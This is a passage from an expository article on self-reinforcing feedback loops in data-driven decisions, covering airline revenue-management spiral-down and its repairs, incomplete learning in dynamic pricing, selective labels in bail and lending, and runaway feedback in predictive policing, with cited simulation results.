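The weakness is that *D* still comes from recorded high-fare sales. If the airline with the 60-seat plane put *d* at 10%, it would protect the 0.83-quantile of its records instead of the 0.75-quantile, and each stage of the decline would last about six times as long as the one before instead of four times. The airline would still lose 75% of its revenue, but after about 1,300 flights instead of 256. In Eijken's simulations, allowing for diversion also reduced the spiral without removing it. Talluri and van Ryzin add that a single probability does not suit an airline with many fares, because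 a refused customer's choice depends on which other fares are open. They also say that the airline cannot directly observe which high-fare sales came from diversion.

### Forecasting by willingness to pay

Later methods repair the forecast. One of them, *Q-forecasting*, which Belobaba and Craig Hopperstad developed, assumes tickets differ only in price, so everyone buys the cheapest one on sale. It converts each past booking into an equivalent number of customers at the lowest fare, then estimates how many of them would pay each higher fare.

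Fiig, Isler and colleagues give an example with six fares in *Optimization of mixed fare structures*. On average, 140 potential customers would fly at $200, of whom about 77 (55%) would pay $600 and about 31 (22%) would pay $1,200. If the airline took ten bookings while $600 was the lowest fare on sale, those bookings would imply about 18 potential customers (10 ÷ 0.55), about four of whom would have paid $1,200. A traditional forecaster would have recorded ten $600 customers and none at $1,200.

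Few airlines have tickets that differ only in price. *Hybrid forecasting*, which Boyd and Kallesen proposed in 2004, separates customers who always take the cheapest ticket from those who want a particular product, such as a refundable one. The airline forecasts demand from the price-driven customers by Q-forecasting and demand from the others in the traditional way, then adds the two forecasts.

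### Adjusting the fares

Even with a correct forecast, the usual seat rule makes a mistake when customers switch. It assumes that each extra ticket sold at $1,000 brings in $1,000. But if everyone buys the cheapest ticket, opening the $1,000 fare also gives a $200 discount to the people who would have paid $1,200. Fiig and colleagues correct the fares for this before they go into the seat-control software. For their six-fare flight the figures are:

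| Lowest fare on sale | Tickets sold | Total revenue | Revenue per extra ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 31.2 | $37,486 | $1,200 |
| $1,000 | 42.1 | $42,167 | $428 |
| $800 | 56.9 | $45,536 | $228 |
| $600 | 76.8 | $46,100 | $28 |
| $400 | 103.7 | $41,486 | −$172 |
| $200 | 140.0 | $28,000 | −$372 |

Opening the $1,000 fare brings in about 11 new customers, who pay about $10,900 between them. The 31 existing customers each pay $200 less, which costs about $6,200. The difference works out at $428 for each new ticket. In general, if the *k*-th fare is the lowest on sale, *Q*ₖ is the number of tickets sold and *TR*ₖ the total revenue, the adjusted fare is

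*f*′ₖ = (*TR*ₖ − *TR*ₖ₋₁)/(*Q*ₖ − *Q*ₖ₋₁).

This is the *marginal revenue transformation*, and the method based on it is *fare adjustment*. The airline opens fares in order of adjusted value until the plane is full or the next value is negative. On a plane with 100 seats it would stop at $600 and leave 23 seats empty, because filling them would lower its revenue.

Fiig and colleagues proved that the adjusted fares and demands are equivalent to a problem in which each customer wants only one kind of ticket. An airline can therefore keep its old optimisation software and change only the inputs. When demand is random, EMSRb makes up to 46 of the 100 seats available at $600 or less with the original fares, and up to 16 with the adjusted fares. In a hybrid market, the adjusted fare is an average of the original and fully adjusted fares, weighted by how many customers want the particular product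 and how many only want a low price.

### Choosing which fares to offer

Talluri and van Ryzin had already treated the problem more generally, without forecasting demand for each fare separately. Their model gives the probability that a customer will buy each ticket, given the tickets on offer, and the airline decides which set of tickets to offer at each moment.

In their example, ticket Y costs $800 and has no restrictions, M costs $500 and requires booking 21 days ahead, and Q costs $450 and also requires a Saturday-night stay. If the airline offers Y and M, an arriving customer brings in $280 on average, because many business travellers qualify for M. If it offers Y and Q, the average is $465, because business travellers who can't stay over Saturday pay $800 and many leisure travellers buy Q. Adding M to Y and Q raises the chance of a sale from 80% to 100% and the average revenue to $505.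 Each customer then brings in an extra $40 and takes up an extra fifth of a seat on average, which is $200 per additional seat sold. The airline should therefore offer M only when it values a remaining seat at less than $200.

To use such a model, the airline has to estimate how customers choose, but its records omit the people who looked at the fares and bought nothing. Talluri and van Ryzin use the *expectation-maximisation method*, which starts with guesses at the arrival rate and customers' price sensitivity. It uses these to calculate, for each period without a sale, the chance that someone came and left. It then re-estimates the arrival rate and price sensitivity as if those chances were data, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

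In a simulation of 15 flights, the choice model earned 12% more than EMSRb with a diversion correction when customers were not very sensitive to price. When customers were very sensitive, the two methods earned the same, because few people would pay more if refused a cheap ticket. The simulated customers chose exactly as the model assumed, so the simulation did not test how the method would perform with a misspecified model.

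### How much revenue the repairs recover

The Passenger Origin–Destination Simulator (PODS), which Hopperstad developed at Boeing, is a harder test because its customers don't follow the airline's model. Each customer has a maximum price, dislikes certain restrictions, and chooses among the tickets on sale at competing airlines. Each airline's system forecasts only from its own past bookings, so a bad forecast affects the data for the next one.

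*Intelligent Aggressiveness* (Weatherford, 2017) used PODS to compare four ways of protecting more seats: hybrid forecasting, fare adjustment, unconstraining, and multiplying the forecast, much as the analysts in Hortaçsu and colleagues' study did by hand. With fairly restricted fares, hybrid forecasting was almost always the best single method. *Hybrid forecasting for airline revenue management in semi-restricted fare structures* (Reyes) tested hybrid forecasting with looser restrictions.

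| Study | Simulated setting | Repair | Revenue gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weatherford | Large global network, more restricted fares | Hybrid forecasting | 0.4–4.3% |
| Weatherford | Domestic network, more restricted fares | Hybrid forecasting | 1.7–4.2% |
| Weatherford | Large global network, less restricted fares | Any one method | 0.8–6.3% |
| Dar | Two networks with simplified or mixed fares | Hybrid forecasting | 1.7–2.6% |
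| Reyes | Some restrictions | Hybrid forecasting | about 3% |
| Reyes | Some restrictions | Fare adjustment as well | about 1% more |
| Fiig and colleagues | Two airlines, no restrictions | Hybrid forecasting | 10% |
| Fiig and colleagues | Two airlines, no restrictions | Fare adjustment as well | 9% more |

The gains are largest where fares have no restrictions, because that is where the traditional system can lose the most revenue from customers buying down. Most real airlines keep some restrictions, so a gain of a few per cent is more realistic than 20%. That is still large for this industry, where Talluri and van Ryzin put the usual difference between optimisation methods at 1–2% of revenue.

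In Fiig and colleagues' simulation without restrictions, the airline with the repaired system filled 68.5% of its seats, down from 85.5%. Its competitor, which had not repaired its own system, took many of the low-fare passengers the airline turned away and earned 14% more.

The repairs recover only part of the revenue airlines lost when they simplified their fares. Dar put that loss at about 16% of revenue, several times the gain from hybrid forecasting. Reyes also found that the gains did not make up for the loss. Better forecasts could not recover all of it, because part of it comes from travellers who no longer face a restriction.

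There is much less evidence from real airlines. Fiig worked at SAS and Isler at Swiss, which used a pricing and seat-control strategy based on Isler's concepts, but their paper reports only simulated revenue. Belobaba reported in his 2008 lecture slides, *Airline Revenue Management*, that many airlines had not adopted the new methods and that some had gone back to hand-written rules because they no longer trusted their forecasts.

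### Estimating what customers would pay

All of these repairs need an estimate of how many customers would pay more if the cheap fare were closed. *Enhancing robustness to forecast errors in availability control for airline revenue management* (Gonçalves and Almada-Lobo, 2024) tests how fare adjustment performs when the demand forecast is wrong, using a simulated cabin with 175 seats, five fares and an average of 250 potential customers. With a perfect forecast, the standard adjustment earned the most. When the forecast probabilities were off by up to 20% in either direction, the airline did best by subtracting 10% less from each fare than the standard adjustment does. With errors of up to 30%, it did best by subtracting 17% less. When the forecast is unreliable, the standard adjustment holds back too many seats, and some of them fly empty.

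Forecast errors cost very little revenue in a simulation by Gonçalves and Almada-Lobo. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the best adjustment from the size of the error and the features of the flight, and it raised revenue by only 0.003% to 0.014%. This suggests that fare adjustment tolerates moderate errors well. However, they set the size of the error themselves and did not feed the resulting sales into the next forecast, so their simulation does not test whether errors grow with retraining.

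Belobaba points out that when tickets differ only in price, an airline sees bookings at a given fare only while all the cheaper fares are closed. Willingness to pay also rises and falls as departure approaches, so the airline needs separate estimates for different stages of the booking period. In *Statistical Methods for Forecasting and Estimating Passenger Willingness-to-Pay in Airline Revenue Management*, Boyer (2010) found that the data for a single route were often too sparse and an average over the whole network was too crude. Grouping routes with similar estimates raised revenue in his simulations.

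Better statistics can't always make up for missing variation in the offers. Talluri and van Ryzin show that if an airline sells only one type of ticket at one price, the same sales could come from many potential customers of whom few buy, or from a smaller number of whom most buy. The two cases call for different prices, but more data at the same price can't distinguish them. Once the protection level on the 60-seat flight has reached zero, the cheap fare stays open until departure, and new records contain no information about who would have paid more. To find out, the airline has to run a price experiment, deliberately closing the cheap fare on some flights to see who still buys.

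## Why a learner can settle on the wrong price for good

Price experiments cost money, and pricing executives usually don't run them, according to a Boston Consulting Group report cited in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014). Instead, sellers commonly estimate a demand curve from past sales, charge the price that would be best if the estimate were exactly right, and estimate again when new sales come in. Researchers call this *certainty-equivalent pricing*. Random variation in sales changes the estimates, and therefore the price, so a seller might hope to learn enough about demand from these price changes without running experiments.

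Even a seller with unlimited stock, a complete sales record and the right kind of demand curve can settle on the wrong price for good. This is called *incomplete learning*. The estimate converges to a wrong value because the chosen actions no longer produce informative data.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose a seller knows that average daily sales at price *p* are either 12 − 2*p* or 6 − *p*/2. If the first curve is true, the best price is 3, which sells 6 units and earns 18. If the second is true, the best price is 6, which sells 3 units and also earns 18. The seller thinks the first curve has a probability of 1/3, so it expects to sell

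(1/3)(12 − 2*p*) + (2/3)(6 − *p*/2) = 8 − *p*,

and the price that maximises *p*(8 − *p*) is 4.

At a price of 4, both curves predict average sales of 4. Actual sales vary from day to day, but if they vary in the same way under both curves, every sales figure is equally likely under both. The seller's belief therefore stays at 1/3, and it charges 4 again the next day. It earns 16 a day for as long as it trades, though it could earn 18 under either curve.

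This seller has the true curve among its candidates, unlike the airline whose customers switched fares, and a complete sales record, unlike the newsagent. It also interprets its data correctly, but sales at a price of 4 don't help it tell which curve is true.

A short experiment would show which curve is right. At a price of 3, the curves predict daily sales of 6 and 4.5. If daily sales have a standard deviation of 3, their average over sixteen days has a standard error of 0.75, so the two predictions are two standard errors apart. The seller expects to earn 15 a day during the test instead of 16, so the test costs 16 in total. Knowing the right curve is worth 2 a day, so the seller would recover that cost in eight days.

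A seller is unlikely to start with a belief of exactly 1/3, but Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) showed in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* that certainty-equivalent pricing can draw a seller towards such a belief from elsewhere. In their main example, customers arrive one at a time, and each buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*, where *p* is the price. The curves cross at a price of 1, and a seller who gives the second curve a probability of 2/3 charges exactly 1. They proved that when both curves are straight lines, the belief can approach this value but never pass it.

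The belief of a seller who starts at 1/2 must therefore converge either to 0 in the second curve, which is correct if the first curve is true, or to 2/3, where the seller is stuck. The expected value of a Bayesian's belief stays constant, so the final belief must average 1/2, and the overall probability of converging to 2/3 must be 3/4. If the second curve is true, the seller always gets stuck. Being stuck costs about 6% of revenue under one curve and 8% under the other. In simulations by Harrison and colleagues, after 500 customers the seller had lost the expected revenue from about 27 of them.

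Crossing curves don't always trap the seller. In a second example, with S-shaped (logit) curves, the best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief passes 0.54. The uninformative price, 0.95, lies between those two prices, so the seller never charges it and soon finds the true curve.

For the straight-line case, Harrison and colleagues tested two repairs. When the seller never charged a price within 0.2 of the uninformative one, its total loss levelled off at the revenue from about seven customers. When it charged a test price of 0.5 whenever its belief came within 0.3 of the trap, it lost the revenue from about four customers over 2,000 sales attempts. A test price of 1 would be useless because the curves cross there, and the loss at that test price was about 144.

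A far-sighted seller may also choose to stop learning. Harrison and colleagues recount that the economists Michael Rothschild, in 1974, and Andrew McLennan, in 1984, studied sellers who follow the best long-run plan but value future revenue less than present revenue. Even these sellers sometimes never find the best price. If sales are noisy and the seller gives future revenue little weight, testing other prices can cost more than knowing the best price is worth to the seller.

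### Fitting a line

A seller usually has to estimate the whole demand curve, and it can then get stuck at many more prices. Suppose the true curve is 12 − 2*p*, which has a best price of 3, and the seller fits a straight line. At a price of 5, it sells 2 units a day on average. The line 4 − 0.4*p* also predicts 2 units at that price, and its best price is 5. At a price of 4, the line 8 − *p* also matches average sales, and its best price is 4. Almost any price has a line that matches average sales there and makes that price look best.

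The certainty-equivalent rule can fail in a related problem, in which someone repeatedly adjusts an input to bring an output to a target, as a doctor might adjust a drug dose. The output depends linearly on the input, with an unknown intercept and slope. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, proved that for some values of the intercept and slope, there is a positive probability that the input settles at the edge of its permitted range instead of at the right value. Earlier simulations by Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, had suggested that the rule always finds the right input.

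den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, extended the proof to pricing. They assume that average demand is a straight line, that the random variation around it is normal with constant variance, and that the best price lies below the highest price the seller will consider. The seller starts with two different prices. By chance, sales at the higher one may look too good, so the fitted line is too flat and recommends the maximum price. From then on, the seller collects data only at the maximum. It learns the demand there very accurately, but its estimate of the slope still depends on the two early observations, and if their errors were large enough, the line stays too flat for ever.

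This may be very unlikely, and den Boer and Zwart add that a manager who saw the price stuck at the maximum would raise the maximum. Their simulations suggest a more general problem, in which prices settle inside the range and the final price is practically never the best one. They also explain why pricing is harder than hitting a target. If a doctor's estimates correctly predict the average response at the chosen dose, that dose achieves the target response even if the estimated slope is wrong. But a seller whose line correctly predicts sales at the current price may still be charging the wrong price.

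*On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) proves that a learner can get stuck on a wrong estimate even without reaching the edges of the range. In the simplest case, the average response is θ*x*, where *x* is the action and θ is an unknown sensitivity. The learner subtracts 1 from its current estimate of θ and uses the result as *x*. If the estimate is 1, the action is 0, so the response is pure noise and the estimate stops changing. When the true θ was 2.5, about 20% of 2,000 simulated learners ended up with an estimate of 1.

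As the action approaches 0, each response contains less information, so the estimate changes less and the next action is also close to 0. Keskin and Zeevi measure the total information by the sum of *x*² over all periods. The estimate converges to the truth if this sum grows without limit, and to 1 if it stays finite. The proof assumes that the noise is normal, that the action responds steadily to the estimate, and that the learner's possible estimates include 1. If θ is known beforehand to be at least 1.5, for example, the learner never takes the uninformative action and is certain to find the truth.

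A learner can stay stuck even when the environment changes. When Keskin and Zeevi let θ move up and down between fixed limits, about 20% of the learners got stuck. When θ kept drifting away from 1, more than 96% of them tracked it. The paper's remedy is to estimate θ from a limited number of recent observations. The closer the recent actions are to 0, the noisier this estimate is, and the noise pushes the next action away from 0 again. A learner that estimates θ from all its data doesn't get this accidental exploration.

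### Keeping prices apart

A more direct remedy is to force the price to vary, and the question is by how much. Researchers judge a pricing policy by its regret, measured here in lost revenue. If *r*(*p*) is expected revenue per period at price *p*, *p*\* is the best price and *pₜ* is the price charged in period *t*, then

Regret(*T*) = the expected value of the sum, over periods 1 to *T*, of *r*(*p*\*) − *r*(*pₜ*).

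If the seller gets stuck at a wrong price, regret grows in proportion to *T*. Regret also grows in proportion to *T* if the seller spends a fixed share of its time on tests, because it keeps losing revenue on them after it has learned the right price.

den Boer and Zwart proposed *controlled variance pricing*. The seller charges the certainty-equivalent price unless it is too close to the average of all past prices. There is a forbidden interval around that average, and if the preferred price falls inside it, the seller charges the best price outside it. The interval shrinks over time, at a rate that keeps the variance of the prices charged so far at or above

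*c* × *t*^(α − 1),

where *c* is a positive constant and α is between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1 and α = 1/2, the seller must stay about 0.22 away from its average price after 100 periods and about 0.07 away after 10,000.

The choice of α balances two costs. Revenue is nearly flat around its peak, so a small pricing error costs an amount proportional to its square. The squared deviations that the interval forces on the seller add up to something of order *T*^α. A wider interval also makes the estimates more accurate, and the loss from estimation errors is of order *T*^(1 − α) × log *T*. Setting α near 1/2 makes the two about equal. The general proof needs α to be slightly above 1/2, so the regret bound is of order

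*T*^(1/2 + δ), where δ can be as small as one likes.

Total regret over 10,000 periods is then little more than ten times the regret over 100, so the average loss per period falls to about a tenth. The guarantee holds if the seller knows the demand curve except for two parameters, the curve doesn't change, and stock never runs out. In simulations with six kinds of demand, the policy lost between 0.2% and 5% of the best possible revenue over 1,000 periods.

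No method can do much better in general. In their 2014 paper, Keskin and Zeevi proved that when demand is a straight line with unknown intercept and slope, every pricing policy has a worst-case regret of at least order √*T*. The seller can learn the slope only by varying its prices, and varying them around the best price loses revenue. They also found that regret stays within order √*T* × log *T* however the seller experiments, as long as the squared deviations of prices from their average add up to at least order √*t* and the squared deviations from the certainty-equivalent price add up to no more than that order.

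A seller who already knows the demand at one price can do much better. Keskin and Zeevi give the example of a bank that has charged the same interest rate for years. One more point is enough to determine the demand line, and every loan at a different rate provides information about it, including loans at the best rate. Regret can then grow as slowly as the logarithm of *T*. But certainty-equivalent pricing can still get stuck at the old rate, and in their simulation its regret grew linearly.

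### A wrong curve that leads to the right price

All these results assume that the seller has chosen the right form for the demand curve, which no real seller can be sure of. Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, asked how much a seller loses by fitting a straight line when true demand is curved. In each round of their method, the seller charges its current best price for a while, then a slightly different price for the same length of time. The seller then fits a line to that round's sales alone and starts the next round with the best price for that line. The rounds get longer and the gap between the two prices narrows, but slowly enough that the difference in sales still stands out from the noise.

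Suppose true average demand is 100 × e^(−*p*/2), for which the best price is 2. The seller starts at 4 and fits a line to demand at two prices close to it. The best price for that line is 3. Refitting near 3 gives 2.5, and refitting near 2.5 gives 2.25, so each round halves the distance to 2. When the price reaches 2, the line is still badly wrong at other prices. It predicts no sales at 4, for example, where the seller sold about 13.5 units.

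The method works because the line matches the true curve in two respects at the current price, the level of sales and the rate at which they fall as the price rises. Write *D*(*p*) for true average demand and *D*′(*p*) for its slope. True revenue is *p* × *D*(*p*), and its slope is

*r*′(*p*) = *D*(*p*) + *p* × *D*′(*p*).

This depends only on the level and slope of demand at *p*, so revenue calculated from the line has the same slope there as true revenue. If true revenue rises with the price, so does the line's, and the seller moves up. Leaving noise aside, the next price is approximately

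*p* + *r*′(*p*)/(2|*D*′(*p*)|).

The seller keeps changing the price in the direction that raises true revenue, even though it doesn't know the shape of the revenue curve, and stops only where *r*′(*p*) is zero. If true revenue has a single peak, that price is the best one.

To keep the steps from overshooting, Besbes and Zeevi require that the curve not bend too sharply, meaning that *D* × |*D*″| must be less than 2(*D*′)² at every price, where *D*″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Exponential demand always meets this condition. S-shaped demand meets it if the chance of a sale stays below 75% at every price the seller considers. Under these conditions, the price converges to the best one, and regret is at most of order (log *T*)² × √*T*, so knowing the true form of the curve would save the seller very little in the long run.

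They also simulated the linear method over 1,000 periods. At one typical setting, it earned 95% of the best possible revenue when demand was linear, 96% when it was exponential and 95% when it was S-shaped. With noisier sales and smaller test steps, the figure for S-shaped demand fell to 80%.

### When the line has one free parameter

The result does not hold if the seller can adjust only one parameter of the line. Suppose the seller in the exponential example knows that 100 people would take the product for free, so it fixes the intercept at 100 and estimates only the slope.

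| Round | Price when fitting intercept and slope | Price when fitting slope only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 2.13 | 1.42 |
| Limit | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| Revenue at the limit | 73.6 | 69.3 |

The second seller goes past the best price and settles where it sells 50 units, because revenue on any line starting at 100 peaks at half the intercept. Its line matches sales at the current price, but its slope is set by joining that point to 100, so the next price it picks may not raise true revenue. If this seller started at the best price of 2, its first re-estimate would move it to 1.58, and it would end up about 6% worse off than if it had never retrained. Testing a second price close by would not help, because a line with a fixed intercept can't match both the current level of sales and the slope the test reveals.

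Besbes and Zeevi compare this kind of convergence to the spiral-down effect. They also show that when demand is very sensitive to price near the limit, prices can swing back and forth indefinitely. A seller might mistake these swings for changes in the market when its own retraining causes them.

Two free parameters aren't always enough to find the best price either. When Besbes and Zeevi fitted the line to all past sales instead of the latest round, a seller who started at 4.5 typically ended up near 2.75 after 10,000 periods. The best price was 2, so the seller lost about 5%. Demand is flatter at high prices, and the old records from there kept the fitted line too flat. Old data is useful when the curve has the right form, but this seller's didn't, so sales at distant prices misrepresented the slope nearby. Controlled variance pricing also fits all past data. Besbes and Zeevi think it may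 cope with a wrong curve because its prices gather around the current best one, but its regret bound doesn't cover that case.

### Misspecification or lack of exploration

A lack of exploration is enough to leave a seller stuck on the wrong price, as the example of the two crossing curves shows, but it doesn't by itself explain a systematic decline. If a Bayesian seller includes the true curve among its candidates and starts with sound beliefs, retraining cannot lower its expected revenue, because the seller could always ignore the new data and keep the old price. Unlucky data can still mislead it in a particular case.

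A wrong model is not enough to trap a learner either, since a seller who fits a straight line to curved demand can still find the best price. Success depends on whether the model can represent how outcomes respond to the decision near the current choice, and whether the data vary enough to estimate that response. The seller with a fixed intercept has a model that cannot represent the response. So does the airline in the spiral, because its forecast does not account for the effect of the protection level.

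Exploration alone would therefore not stop the protection level from falling at the airline with the 60-seat plane. Suppose the airline protected every seat on every tenth flight as a test and otherwise kept its method. Each test flight would record 50 high-fare sales, but these flights would make up only a tenth of the records, too few to keep the 0.75-quantile from falling. They would slow the decline about as much as allowing for 10% diversion did, and the protection level on the ordinary flights would still reach zero.

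## Missing outcomes for the people a system turns away

A seller stuck at the wrong price still sees how many people buy at that price, but a system with selective labels records no outcome for the people it turns away. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. The outcome records therefore cover only the people judges chose to release, who are not a random sample of everyone charged.

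This makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm would decide better than a judge, because nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if released. The judge may also have seen something that isn't in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines this complication. Suppose two defendants have identical files, and the judge jails the one who threatened a witness in court. A model that learns only from the released defendant will underestimate the risk for people with that file.

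Differences between decision-makers can reveal some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses the fact that a lenient loan officer approves some applicants whom a strict one would refuse. A lender that replaces its officers with one model and one cutoff loses this variation.

### Groups that a lender never approves

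Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, say that a system *censors* people with certain features if every model it uses from some round onwards refuses them, so that it never records an outcome for anyone like them. The unlucky segments in the ten-loan example fit this definition. The refusals may be correct, since everyone in the group might have defaulted, but the lender can't find out. Chien and colleagues cite an estimate that about 26 million Americans face a similar problem, because they can't get credit without a credit history and can't build a history without credit.

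None of the four causes they describe requires bad luck. For example, the starting data may be biased. American lenders used to refuse loans in and around mostly Black neighbourhoods, so their records contained no repayments from many of the people who lived there. A lender may also raise its cutoff in a recession and shut out a group it had been approving. Or the population may shift, for instance when proof of home ownership becomes optional and some owners stop supplying it.

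The remaining cause is uneven data quality. Suppose 70 of every 100 people in a group would repay, but errors turn 40% of their repayments into recorded defaults. The records then show 42 repayments per 100 people, and a lender with a 50% cutoff refuses the group. A larger starting sample would not help, because the recorded rate would still be about 42%.

Chien and colleagues simulated each cause. For biased starting data, they chose a group making up 15% of the population and deleted the initial records of all its members who had repaid. The lender refused the whole group in every later round. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random repayer above a random defaulter (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

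| Cause | AUC on collected data: group refused | AUC on collected data: no such problem | AUC on whole population: group refused | AUC on whole population: no such problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased starting data | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.660 | 0.756 |
| Uneven data quality | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| Changed cutoff | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.638 | 0.756 |
| Population shift | 0.787 | 0.756 | 0.614 | 0.756 |

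The lender that refuses the group looks at least as accurate on the data it collects as the one that doesn't, and usually slightly more accurate, because its test data leave out the people it is wrong about. Retraining doesn't help either, since the model has a separate weight for group membership and other people's repayments contain no information about that weight.

Retraining can even push the estimates further from the truth. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every loan applicant would repay. A feature *x* is +1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the rest. The lender's model predicts a repayment chance of 1/(1 + e^(−θ*x*)), where the single parameter θ must lie between 0 and some maximum, say 3. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%.

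With θ at 0.1, the two predictions are 52.5% and 47.5%, so the lender approves only the 10%, who all repay. Refitting the model to their records moves θ to its maximum, and the predictions become 95% and 5%. The lender refuses the same people as before, but with far more confidence. If it later lowered its cutoff to 45%, it would still refuse the 90%, whom it would have approved under the old model. If the refit had included everyone's outcomes, θ would have moved to 0 and the lender would have approved everybody.

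### Patrols that follow their own finds

Police records have a similar gap, because officers don't discover crimes in places they don't patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. A city has one officer and two regions, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded incident in A and each black ball for one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the matching region. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of that colour.

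Suppose the regions have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Days without a find change nothing, so they can be skipped. The first find is equally likely to be in either region. If it is in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the next find is in A with probability 2/3. After another find in A, the probability is 3/4. Three finds in a row in A therefore have a probability of

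1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4,

twice the figure for three heads in a row. The officer would then go to A on 80% of days, although B has just as much crime.

In the long run, the share of patrols going to A settles at a random value. If the urn started with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one region ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols. In general, the final share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour. If earlier policing left 600 records for A and 400 for B, the new data do not correct that imbalance, and A's final share is usually within about three percentage points of 60%.

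When the rates differ, the result is more extreme. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, then B eventually gets all the patrols, with probability one. The balls grow like money in two savings accounts that pay 10% and 11% interest, where the second account eventually holds nearly all the money. This can take a very long time. At average growth rates, the number of black balls grows as the 1.1th power of the number of red ones, so from an equal start B's share reaches two thirds only after A's records have grown about a thousandfold. Dropping old records, as real systems do, speeds this up because it keeps the urn small.

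The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to discard some finds. Let *x* be the share of patrols that go to A, and λ_A and λ_B the chances that a patrol finds a crime in each region. The officer keeps a find in A with probability 1 − *x* and a find in B with probability *x*. New records for A and B then arrive at the rates

*x*(1 − *x*)λ_A and *x*(1 − *x*)λ_B,

which are in the same ratio as the crime rates. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the officer drops 90% of the finds there and 10% of those in B. The method does nothing for a region that gets no patrols at all.

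Residents also report crime to police, and in the model these reports don't depend on patrols. If reports and finds have equal weight in the 10% and 11% example, the formula in the paper gives B about 54% of the patrols, close to the correct 52%. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and say their correction might not work in that case. The model also assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate and don't deter it. Deterrence would weaken the loop, since officers would find less crime in the places they visited most.

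The evidence from real police data is limited. Ensign and colleagues started their simulations from police records in Oakland, California, and used estimates of drug use to set the true crime rates. Of the two regions with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of the patrols. It eventually received all of them under the uncorrected urn model, but stayed near the right share under the corrected one. Ensign and colleagues also tested PredPol, a commercial program that several American cities used. Its predictions varied widely between runs. Filtering its inputs in the same way brought the predictions close to the correct ratio, though they remained noisy. The Oakland data came from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, which was also a simulation. Neither study followed a police department's actual patrols through successive rounds of predictions.

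### Approving some people at random

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels. Researchers have therefore also looked at changing the decisions themselves.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves that a lender with a fixed cutoff can keep using a bad rule. The lender looks for the rule that would have earned the most on its records. Those records contain nobody it refused, so a rule that also approved a refused group would have earned the same on them, and the lender has no reason to switch. The paper recommends policies that give every kind of applicant some chance of approval.

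Chien and colleagues tested this remedy in simulations with twelve rounds and 100 new applicants per round. The table shows the results for a group that the lender always refused at first, in a scenario where every feature in the model really affects repayment. It includes recourse, in which the lender tells refused applicants what to change to get a loan. Gains and losses are relative to a lender that does nothing about the problem.

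| Lender's approach | Share of group approved | AUC on whole population | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0% | 0.671 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Approve 1% of refused applicants at random | 14.6% | 0.738 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The same, favouring those with the lowest scores | 21.3% | 0.744 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Recourse | 41.6% | 0.727 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Recourse and random approval | 53.0% | 0.738 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
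| Unbiased starting data | 58.6% | 0.777 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Random approval works even when nobody knows which group the lender is wrongly refusing, but it is slow when that group is small. If a lender refuses 100 people a round and one of them belongs to the group, a 1% chance of approval yields, on average, one record from the group every hundred rounds. Favouring applicants with the lowest scores helps when the model badly underrates the group. In two other scenarios, it left the group's approval rate at 1.2%, compared with about 12% when applicants were chosen purely at random.

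A default on a trial loan costs the lender money, but it may hurt the borrower more, because it damages their credit record and can rule out later loans. Much of the benefit of trial loans goes to future applicants from the same group. Chien and colleagues therefore think random approval may be unethical in lending, hiring and disease screening. They argue that even though applicants can turn a loan down, people may accept loans they can't afford because an offer suggests the lender is confident of repayment. Favouring applicants with the lowest scores makes this worse, because it directs trial loans to the people the model rates as most likely to default.

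Random approval also treats people with identical files differently, which is hard to explain to those who are rejected. Chien and colleagues suggest that this might be considered fair in lending but could violate the constitutional right to equal treatment in decisions based on predicted reoffending.

The objection is somewhat weaker when the alternative is a fixed cutoff, which also harms people without their consent. Creditworthy members of a refused group go without loans in every round. The lender could take on most of the risk by forgiving defaults on trial loans, but borrowers would then have less reason to repay, and the trial would no longer measure how people repay ordinary loans.

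### When a trial loan pays for itself

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out how long a lender should go on testing if it cares only about its own long-run reward and can't tell applicants apart. After *n* outcomes, counting any that its initial belief stands for, the lender estimates the repayment chance at *p̂*. Let γ be the weight it puts on a reward from the next applicant compared with the same reward from this one. The value of its position is

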